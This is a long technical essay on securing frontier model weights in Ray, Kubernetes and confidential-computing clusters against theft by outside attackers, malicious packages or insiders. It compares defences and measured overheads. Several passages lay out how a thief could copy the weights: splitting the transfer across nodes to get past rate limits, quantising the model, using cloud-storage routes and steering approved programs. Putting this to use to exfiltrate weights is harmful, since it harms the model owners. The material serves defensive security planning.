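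Operators often make mistakes with such rules, so Red Hat has made them automatic in version 3.0 of OpenShift AI. The platform applies three controls to every Ray cluster that a user creates:

- Kubernetes network rules block connections from pods outside the cluster.
- Ray's processes use certificates to authenticate each other and encrypt their traffic.
- Anyone who opens the dashboard has to log in through the platform.

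This answers the strongest objection to Anyscale's reliance on the network boundary, that many operators never built one. A user who knows nothing about Ray's security still gets a closed cluster. However, Red Hat sells the platform, and its account reports no attempt to break through the controls. The controls also mainly restrict who can get in, so a malicious package in an employee's job would already be past all three. Red Hat does not describe any limit on how fast a job can send data out.

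### A job's rights on its own node

Running jobs without root would have made it harder for the REF3364 attackers to hide and for the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers to add their SSH key to root's account. But a job doesn't need root to mine cryptocurrency or open a shared folder, and removing root does little to protect the model weights unless the serving program runs in a separate cluster.

A sandbox can isolate a job better than an ordinary container. In an ordinary container, programs send their requests for files, memory and network connections directly to the node's Linux kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape. The open-source program gVisor handles most of these requests itself, which exposes less of the kernel to attack.

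*gVisor sandboxes for Ray clusters on GKE* (Kim and Moritz, 2026) introduced an experimental library that lets Ray create gVisor sandboxes. Google, which published the post, says the system started 100,000 of them in 17.3 seconds across thousands of nodes. The speed matters in reinforcement learning, where a language model may write many small programs that have to run before training can continue. But the library protects a cluster only from code that a developer chooses to put in a sandbox, and an attacker who can submit an ordinary Ray job has no reason to use one.

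### Narrow roles and short-lived credentials

An operator on AWS can keep jobs from obtaining the machine's cloud credentials by configuring the metadata service so that its replies don't reach containers with their own network address. This doesn't work when Ray runs directly on the machine or in a container that shares the machine's network. In those cases, the operator needs a firewall rule on the node.

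An operator can keep ordinary tasks away from the autoscaler's role by telling Ray that the head node has no processor cores available. A hostile task can still declare that it needs no cores and request to run there, and a job's entrypoint runs on the head node by default. The setting helps with performance, but for security the operator has to put the head node's credentials where jobs cannot read them.

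On Kubernetes, an operator can give the serving program its own service account and link it to a cloud role that can read the bucket holding the weights. Other pods on the same machine do not receive that role. Removing the Ray nodes' full access to S3 also closes the route Aqua Security described from Ray's default role to control of the whole AWS account.

A stolen credential is less useful if it expires quickly. Arderne (2026) explains in *Workload identity (OIDC)* that Trigger.dev, a commercial service that runs background jobs, lets tasks request tokens that expire after five minutes. Each token identifies the customer's project and environment, so test jobs can have fewer permissions than production jobs, but tasks in the same environment share an identity.

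A thief who stole a five-minute token for the 800-gigabyte model could use it from another machine. At 10 gigabits per second, they could download 375 gigabytes, less than half of the model, before the token expired. But if the malicious code were still running in the job, it could request a new token every five minutes and finish the download. A short token lifetime therefore works best when the storage service also accepts requests for the weights only from the company's own network.

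### How long it takes to copy 800 gigabytes

An operator can also slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the cluster. Copying the 800-gigabyte model takes about 11 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 18 hours at 100 megabits per second.

A serving cluster can work within the lower limit if it sends mostly text. If the company's 50 copies of the model each produced 10,000 characters a second, the text would take up about 4 megabits per second. Formatting would add to this, but the total would normally stay well under the limit. A cluster that generates video would need a much higher limit, which would give it correspondingly less protection.

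The limit has to apply to the cluster's total traffic. If the operator limited each of the 100 serving nodes to 100 megabits per second, an attacker could use Ray to run a program on every node, each sending a different part of the model. Together the nodes would send 10 gigabits per second, and the theft would again take 11 minutes.

Cloud storage can provide another way around the limit. Clusters often have a fast private connection to it, because a training job may need to save terabytes at a time. Unless the operator restricts this connection to the company's own buckets, a job may be able to use it to copy the weights to an attacker's bucket. An attacker with stolen cloud credentials may be able to download the weights directly from the storage service, without going through the cluster.

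A thief could also shrink the model by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen. That would reduce it from 800 gigabytes to about 200, with some loss of quality, and copying it would take less than four and a half hours at 100 megabits per second.

The extra hours help only if someone notices the transfer and can stop it. An attacker could copy the full-size model more than three times at the lower speed between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday. An operator needs an alarm that someone answers at night and on weekends, or a device that automatically cuts the connection after a set amount of data.

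Some operators allow outbound connections only to approved destinations. This would block most reverse shells and connections to mining pools, but the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers kept their malware on GitLab and GitHub, which many companies need for their own work. A company can avoid allowing those sites by keeping copies of approved code and packages on its own servers.

### Measures against the steps of an attack

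| Measure | Entry | Credential theft | Spread | Copying of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray's shared token | Blocks strangers, but not an employee's job with a malicious package | No effect once a job runs; the job can steal the token too | No effect within the cluster | No effect once a job runs |
| Kubernetes authentication for Ray | As above, and an administrator can remove one user | Jobs can still read the cluster's shared service account token | Can keep a user out of other Ray clusters | No effect once a job runs |
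| Separate clusters | No effect on the cluster attacked | Protects credentials kept on other clusters | Confines a job to one cluster if tokens and networks are separate too | Blocks research jobs if they share no folder or role with serving |
| Inbound network rules | Block outsiders, but not jobs from approved machines | No effect | Block connections to other clusters | Little effect |
| Non-root jobs | No effect | Protect files that belong to other accounts | No effect through Ray; less control over each node | Little effect while jobs share an account |
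| Blocked machine credentials | No effect | Protect the node's cloud role, but not secrets in variables or files | Stop the job from using the role to create or change machines | Block downloads that rely on that role |
| Narrow, short-lived cloud roles | No effect | Make stolen credentials less useful | Limit damage to the rest of the cloud account | Block jobs whose role cannot read the weights |
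| Outbound limits | No effect | Little effect, because passwords and keys are small | No effect within the cluster | Slow the copying if they cover every way out |

A token and a firewall offer the most protection for the least work if an operator is mainly worried about strangers mining cryptocurrency. Narrow roles and a separate serving cluster matter more for an operator with valuable model weights, because they also protect against a malicious package or a job submitted by an employee. This ranking is based on how the attacks worked, because neither Ray's developers nor the companies that sell these protections have published a test of how often each one stops an attack.

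### The jobs that need the weights, and the orchestrator

The serving program needs access to the model's weights, so the company can't remove that access. If the malicious package is in that program instead of the data-cleaning job, its code already runs on the serving cluster with permission to open the bucket that holds the weights. It can also read the weights from memory. Of the measures in the table, only a limit on outgoing data would still hinder the theft. The company can make this attack less likely by using fewer outside packages in the serving program and letting fewer people change it.

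An attacker who takes over the orchestrator can get the same access without changing the serving program. With control of the Kubernetes API server, the attacker can grant themselves `ray:write`, remove the network rules and start a new pod under the serving team's service account. The cloud provider will then give that pod the narrow role, because it relies on the cluster to establish each program's identity.

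Such an attacker may not have to break into the control plane. Many companies keep their clusters' configuration in a code repository, and the clusters apply any changes made there. Alex Schapiro of Strix, which sells automated security testing, describes in *We wanted to use Baseten for inference* (2026) how his company's software examined Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies. In about 25 minutes, the software found a GitHub token in a public container image. The token had administrator rights over several of Baseten's repositories, including the one that controls its clusters. The image dated from March 2023, and the token still worked in July 2026.

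Baseten replaced the token by the next afternoon, and Schapiro does not report that anyone had misused it. But a person with those rights could probably have changed which programs the clusters ran, and the clusters would have applied the change as an ordinary update.

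## Keeping plaintext weights out of the orchestrator's reach

To keep model weights from an attacker who controls the orchestrator, an operator needs a separate system to approve any code that accesses the weights. This could be a small program on each node, a company-wide review system, or a service that holds the key to the encrypted weights. The orchestrator would still place and stop jobs.

### Flux and the signed request

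Flux is an orchestrator for supercomputers, developed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Slurm runs a root process on every node, but in Flux, according to Flux Framework's *flux-security*, the only component that runs as root is a helper called the Independent Minister of Privilege, which starts jobs and sends them signals. Flux Framework's *15/Independent Minister of Privilege for Flux* describes how a job reaches it:

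1. The user's software writes a request that contains the command, the user's ID, an expiry time and the name of the account that may use the request. It then signs all of this.
2. Flux, which runs under an ordinary account, queues the request and chooses nodes.
3. On each node, Flux starts the helper and gives it the signed request.
4. The helper checks the signature and the expiry time, and checks that the account calling it is the one the user named.
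5. The helper prepares the node, switches to the user's account and starts a program called the job shell. The job shell checks the signature again and runs the command.

The signature also covers the command's arguments, environment variables and working directory, so even the account that runs Flux cannot forge a request. An attacker who took over Flux could not run their own program as the serving team. They also could not push out a malicious root script, as an attacker who controlled slurmctld sometimes could, because the helper runs only scripts named in its own configuration and passes them no command-line arguments. An example in Flux Framework's *flux config security imp* also limits the helper to one calling account and one job shell.

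The attacker could still run a valid request a second time before it expires. The helper logs every run, which lets an administrator discover the repeat but does not prevent it. The attacker could also change which GPUs and other devices a job may use, since Flux's specification lets the orchestrator's account set those options without a signature.

The signature protects the command, but not necessarily the files that the command opens. If a signed job runs a script from a shared folder that Flux's account can change, the attacker can replace the script, as Orca Security did on Azure, and the signature remains valid. The protection also depends on how a site signs its requests, which Flux leaves to plug-ins. With MUNGE, anyone who becomes root on one node can copy the shared key and sign for every user. The helper also doesn't stop an attacker from gaining root in some other way and reading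 plaintext weights from the serving program's memory.

### Google's rule against unreviewed programs

Google says its orchestrator, Borg, launches more than 4 billion containers a week. Google (2019) announced a paper on Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), which limits what one person can run without a colleague's approval. The check is meant to stop malicious employees and outsiders with stolen employee credentials.

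Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains the process. A second engineer reviews each code change. An isolated build system then builds the program and signs a record of which source files went into it. Every service has a policy specifying which code and configuration may run under its identity, and changes to the policy also require review. Borg's controller checks with Binary Authorization for Borg whether a new job complies with the policy before giving the job the certificate that proves its identity to other services.

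Suppose Google kept the 800-gigabyte model behind such a service identity. An attacker with one engineer's password could write a program to copy the weights, but BAB would refuse to run the program under that identity until another engineer had approved it. Google writes that it often lacks the same review controls for changes made by outside developers, so a malicious package might be more likely to get through.

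However, BAB as Google describes it does not protect against a compromised controller. The controller both requests BAB's decision and issues the certificates, so an attacker who controlled it could presumably issue a certificate to any program without checking with BAB. To prevent this, the storage service would need evidence of which program is running on the machine from a source other than the controller.

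Google also lets engineers deploy unreviewed code in an emergency if they give a written justification, and BAB notifies the security team and the service's owners. At least once a day, a separate check looks for jobs that violate their policy. A thief with a fast connection needs only eleven minutes to copy the model, so the notification is much more useful than the daily check.

### Confidential containers and execution policies

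Some processors can run a confidential virtual machine (VM), whose memory they encrypt with keys that the host's software never receives. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. The processor can also provide attestation, a signed statement of the software the VM loaded at startup. If the owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a service outside the cluster, that service can require this statement before releasing the key.

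*Parma* (Johnson, Volos and colleagues, 2023) explains why attestation at the start is not enough for containers. A program on the host, called the shim, normally tells an agent inside the VM which containers to start. A malicious host could start the approved containers, wait until they have received the key, and then order the agent to start another container that copies the weights. The original attestation statement would still be accurate, because it describes only what the VM had loaded before the key arrived.

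Parma, a design from Microsoft, adds an execution policy to the VM. The agent checks each command from the host against this policy before carrying it out. The policy lists the cryptographic hash of each layer of a container's files and the required order of the layers. It also specifies the container's command, environment variables and folders. The agent can refuse commands to start an extra process, send out a log or dump part of a program's memory. The processor includes the policy's hash in its signed statement, so the key service can determine which commands the agent will accept later.

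Johnson and colleagues describe this as an inductive proof. The VM starts in a known state, and each permitted command leads to another acceptable state, so no sequence of permitted commands can break the protection. The proof holds only if the policy is strict enough and the software in the VM works correctly. That software includes a Linux kernel, so the trusted computing base is much larger than Flux's helper.

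Microsoft uses Parma in Azure Container Instances. The open-source project Confidential Containers brings a similar design to Kubernetes. The project's *Policies* distinguishes the agent's policy from two that the key service uses. One determines which evidence from the hardware is acceptable, and the other which workload may receive which secret.

### One serving job and what the orchestrator sees

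Suppose the company moves its 800-gigabyte model to servers with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Each GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so one server can hold the whole model. The table follows one copy of the model. The early steps come from Edgeless Systems' documentation for Contrast, its software for confidential containers, and the key release step follows Parma. "The orchestrator" here includes the host software that carries out its commands.

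| What happens | What the orchestrator sees |
|---|---|
| The serving team encrypts the weights, uploads them and gives the key to a service outside the cluster | At most, an encrypted file |
| The team generates a policy and submits it with the pod's description | The names of the images, the commands and the policy, all in readable form |
| Kubernetes assigns the pod to a server | The resources the pod needs |
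| The host starts a confidential VM and gives the processor a hash of the configuration, including the policy | The VM's start-up software and the hash, but afterwards only encrypted memory |
| Software in the VM compares the policy with the hash, and the agent begins to enforce it | Whether the VM is still running |
| The host asks the agent to start the serving container | Its own request and the agent's answer |
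| The VM sends the signed statements and a new public key to the key service, which encrypts the weights' key so that only this VM can read it | The size and timing of encrypted messages |
| The VM downloads the weights, decrypts them and loads them onto the GPUs | About 800 gigabytes of encrypted traffic |
| The model answers customers' queries | The amount of traffic, if the encrypted connections end inside the VM |

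A captured orchestrator can interfere at several of these steps without obtaining the weights. If it replaces the policy, the hash changes and the key service does not release the key. If it starts an ordinary pod under the serving team's service account, the pod has no valid statement to send, although it could have read the weights if a cloud role had been their only protection. If the orchestrator requests a command line inside the real serving container, the agent rejects the request.

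NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode to protect the plaintext weights in GPU memory. It encrypts traffic to and from the processor and produces its own signed statement.

### A service without remote access

Apple has used a similar separation since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which runs AI models too large for a phone. Its servers have no remote shell or debugging tools, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*. They run only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add code while a server is running. Even during an outage, Apple's engineers receive only a fixed set of measurements and logs.

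In Apple's design, the user's phone does the job of the key service, encrypting each request so that only servers running publicly listed software can read it. A load balancer suggests which servers should handle the request, as a scheduler would, but has no key to read it. In *PCC* (2024), the security consultancy Trail of Bits judged the design "far better than many other existing designs."

In 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes protections beyond confidential computing. For components that could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors. It also records all the Google hardware in the service in a ledger that nobody can secretly alter. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections during that summer's preview.

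Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is good evidence that a company can operate a large AI service without giving its engineers general remote access. It does not show that weights can be kept from a company's own staff, because Apple designed it to protect users' requests and Apple controls all the software.

Inference is also much easier to protect than training. An inference service runs the same program for days or weeks and only has to read the weights. A training program changes the weights continually, writes checkpoints and exchanges large amounts of data with other servers. Researchers also need to find out why a run has slowed down or started to fail. Some training frameworks speed up their calculations by generating new machine code while they run, which PCC does not allow. NVIDIA's confidential mode disables detailed GPU profiling, which engineers use to tune training, because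 the profiler could leak protected data.

### Measured costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports the best recent measurements, from running the same workloads with and without confidential computing on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops confidential computing software and so benefits from low overhead figures, but the paper describes the set-up in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

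The researchers found that encryption slows communication but barely affects the GPUs' arithmetic. Each command to a GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, so a program that sends some 180 separate commands for every step of text generation slows down a lot unless it bundles them. With unmodified software, serving a model on one GPU could be 35 to 39% slower. After the researchers bundled the commands and changed how the software copied each new piece of text back from the GPU, the slowdown fell below 1%.

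Encryption also slows model loading. The encrypted connection to each GPU carried about 10 gigabytes a second, so loading 100 gigabytes onto each of eight GPUs at once would take about ten seconds. That hardly matters to a service that loads a model once a week. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found, on an older H100, that slower loading matters a great deal to a service that keeps switching models.

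Estimates for training differ widely. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that one model took over 40 times as long to train on four GPUs with TEEs as without them. But NVIDIA had not released the drivers needed for the test, so the team used its own software to imitate the encryption between GPUs. That model also processed only one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation between the encrypted exchanges. Asad and Grunseid's results for real encryption hardware are a better guide to current servers.

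| Hardware | Workload | Cost of protection | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s, Intel TDX | Serving a model of 229 billion weights, long answers | About 3% lower throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, Intel TDX | The same model, short answers | 14% lower throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, Intel TDX | Training a model of 41 billion weights with 16-bit numbers | 13% more time | Asad and Grunseid |
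| Eight B200s, Intel TDX | Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time | Asad and Grunseid |
| One H100 | Serving several models that take turns in memory | 31 to 41% lower throughput | Martínez Ibarra and colleagues |
| Four GPUs, encryption imitated in software | Training GPT-2 XL | 41.6 times as long; 3 times after tuning | Lee and colleagues |
| AMD server processor, SEV-SNP | Answering requests with NVIDIA's Triton server | 26% lower throughput, plus 1% for the policy | Johnson and colleagues |

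If the company serves 50 copies of its model on 50 servers, a 3% loss means renting about two more servers. The loss for a large training run is unknown, because Asad and Grunseid tested a single server. Under the protection they used, network cards cannot exchange data directly with GPU memory, so data going to another server has to pass through both servers' ordinary processors and be encrypted along the way. They did not measure how long this takes. The training state for a trillion weights, which needs at least 25 of the older servers described earlier, would have to cross these connections constantly.

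Newer hardware may reduce the problem. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs, but a run on thousands of GPUs would still have to send data between racks.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections that confidential VMs depend on. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, cites BadRAM and Battering RAM, which make a processor access one memory location in place of another. Battering RAM uses a cheap device attached to the server's memory. Other attacks need only control of the host's software, including several cited in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, that send a VM false interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause to handle something else.

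An attacker who has captured an orchestrator over the internet can't attach a device to a server, though a dishonest data centre employee might, so software-only attacks are more relevant to a remote attacker. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one against AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which each chip derives its attestation keys. AMD had designed those keys so that a chip running old, vulnerable firmware could not pass as an updated one. An attacker with the secret could get around this protection and presumably sign a false statement that the key service would accept.

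Designers often exclude such attacks from their claims. Johnson and colleagues exclude side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect evidence such as timing. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting facts about AI models, excludes physical attacks and denial of service.

These results are a strong reason not to rely on the hardware alone, but it still helps, because an attacker with root on the host also needs a working attack on that model of processor to read the weights from a confidential VM's memory. An operator can make this harder by keeping the limits on outgoing data and by refusing keys to processors with known flaws, although some flaws have no software fix.

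### Who approves the policy

Attestation by the processor can prove which policy the agent enforces, but not whether that policy is adequate. Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo* calls the default agent policy in its version of confidential containers "permissive". A company that kept this default could have valid attestation while the host could still run extra commands in the environment that holds the weights.

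The key service therefore has to accept only the hashes of strict policies, and somebody has to choose those hashes. If the Kubernetes administrators also manage the key service, an attacker with an administrator's credentials can approve a malicious workload and then start it. The same attack works if the service runs as an ordinary pod on the cluster it is meant to protect. The service gives much more protection if it runs elsewhere, under different administrators, and requires two people to approve each new hash.

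The approvers also depend on the system that builds the programs. Someone with the GitHub token that Strix found at Baseten might have been able to change a program before anyone calculated its hash. BAB's signed build records would help, because the approvers could check which source code the program came from.

### Code that changes every hour

Approving exact versions works well for a serving program that changes once a week, but research code may change many times a day. If 50 researchers each made eight changes a day and each review took ten minutes, reviewing would take about 67 hours a day, which is more than eight full-time reviewers could do. The researchers would also have to wait for each approval.

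Google lists the iterative development of machine learning code as an exception to BAB's normal reviews and says it uses "alternative controls", which it does not describe. Johnson and colleagues note that any update to a container requires a new execution policy and a change to every key-release rule that mentions the old policy. They leave a more flexible kind of policy to future work. Slides from the 2025 FOSDEM conference call attestation of containers "tricky" for much the same reason and conclude that a policy may not be fully adequate.

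A company could sign every new version automatically without slowing work, but the signature would then prove only that the program came from the company's build system. A malicious package that a researcher added could have a valid signature and access to the weights within an hour. Flux has the same limitation, since a user's software can sign a request without anyone having read the code.

Dividing the work so that only reviewed programs run where the best weights are, as the SL5 draft proposes, is more promising. But some research needs the best model, such as fine-tuning it or studying its internal calculations. For this research, reviewed programs could offer a fixed set of operations, such as running the model on a chosen dataset and returning the scores. Researchers would lose some freedom, and attackers would have a new way to attack the programs, through their inputs.

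### Steering an approved program

A program with a valid hash can still do harm if an attacker controls its inputs. Suppose an approved program saves checkpoints to whatever address an environment variable specifies. A compromised orchestrator could set that variable to the address of an attacker's storage bucket, and the program would send the weights there.

BAB and Parma both allow for this. BAB's default policy requires engineers to review a job's configuration as well as its code, and a Parma policy can fix the value of every environment variable. But whoever writes the policy has to notice which settings are dangerous, and the policy may not cover some inputs. Edgeless Systems warns that Contrast does not check the integrity of volumes other than a container's main one, including those Kubernetes uses to deliver configuration and secrets. If the bucket's address is stored on one of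 these volumes, an attacker can change it without changing the policy's hash.

Pickle files are even more dangerous, because they can bring new code into an approved program. Trail of Bits describes its Sleepy Pickles attack, which replaces a model's weights as a program loads them. A company can avoid this kind of attack by using file formats that contain only numbers and having the program check each file's signature before opening it.

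Even if a policy specified every byte of a Ray worker, the worker would still run any function that a driver sent it. The agent's policy controls commands from the host, but these functions arrive as ordinary network messages to a program that the policy allows. Ray's token authentication would not help if Kubernetes supplied the token, because an attacker who controlled the API server could read it.

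To use Ray in this design, the company would have to run the head node, the workers and the driver's code inside attested VMs and have them reject messages from outside those VMs. Kubernetes could remain untrusted, but Ray would have to be trusted because it would be part of the software that handles the weights. The company would also have to close the Jobs API or limit it to approved programs.

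Even a serving program with fixed settings must accept queries from customers, and a flaw in how it reads them could let an attacker take it over. On Google's servers, Apple's software reads each new request in a separate process and keeps the attested keys in another VM that receives no outside input. This limits what an attacker gains from such a flaw, though the process that runs the model still needs the weights.

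### Stopping jobs and restoring old versions

None of these designs stops an attacker who controls the orchestrator from shutting down the service. The attacker can stop all 50 copies of the model, block new ones from starting or, if the orchestrator has permission, delete the encrypted weights. They can then demand a ransom to end the disruption. The company can prepare by storing a backup of the weights and their key where the orchestrator can't reach them, and by staying able to start the service on another cluster.

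If the key service still accepts an old version of the serving program, an attacker who has captured the orchestrator can also start that version and exploit a flaw that the company has since fixed. The company therefore has to withdraw approval for old versions promptly. Withdrawing approval does not take the key away from VMs that already have it, so the company also has to stop those VMs, and it may need help from outside the orchestrator to do so.

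Stored data has a similar weakness. Parma detects an altered block on a writable disk, but not a block replaced with an older version that the VM wrote. During training, an attacker could replace the latest checkpoint with yesterday's and waste a day of computing. Johnson and colleagues explain that a tree of hashes over the whole disk would detect this but make every write much slower. For checkpoints, which a program may save only once an hour, a faster remedy is to record the hash of the newest one with the key service and have the training program check the stored checkpoint against it before resuming.
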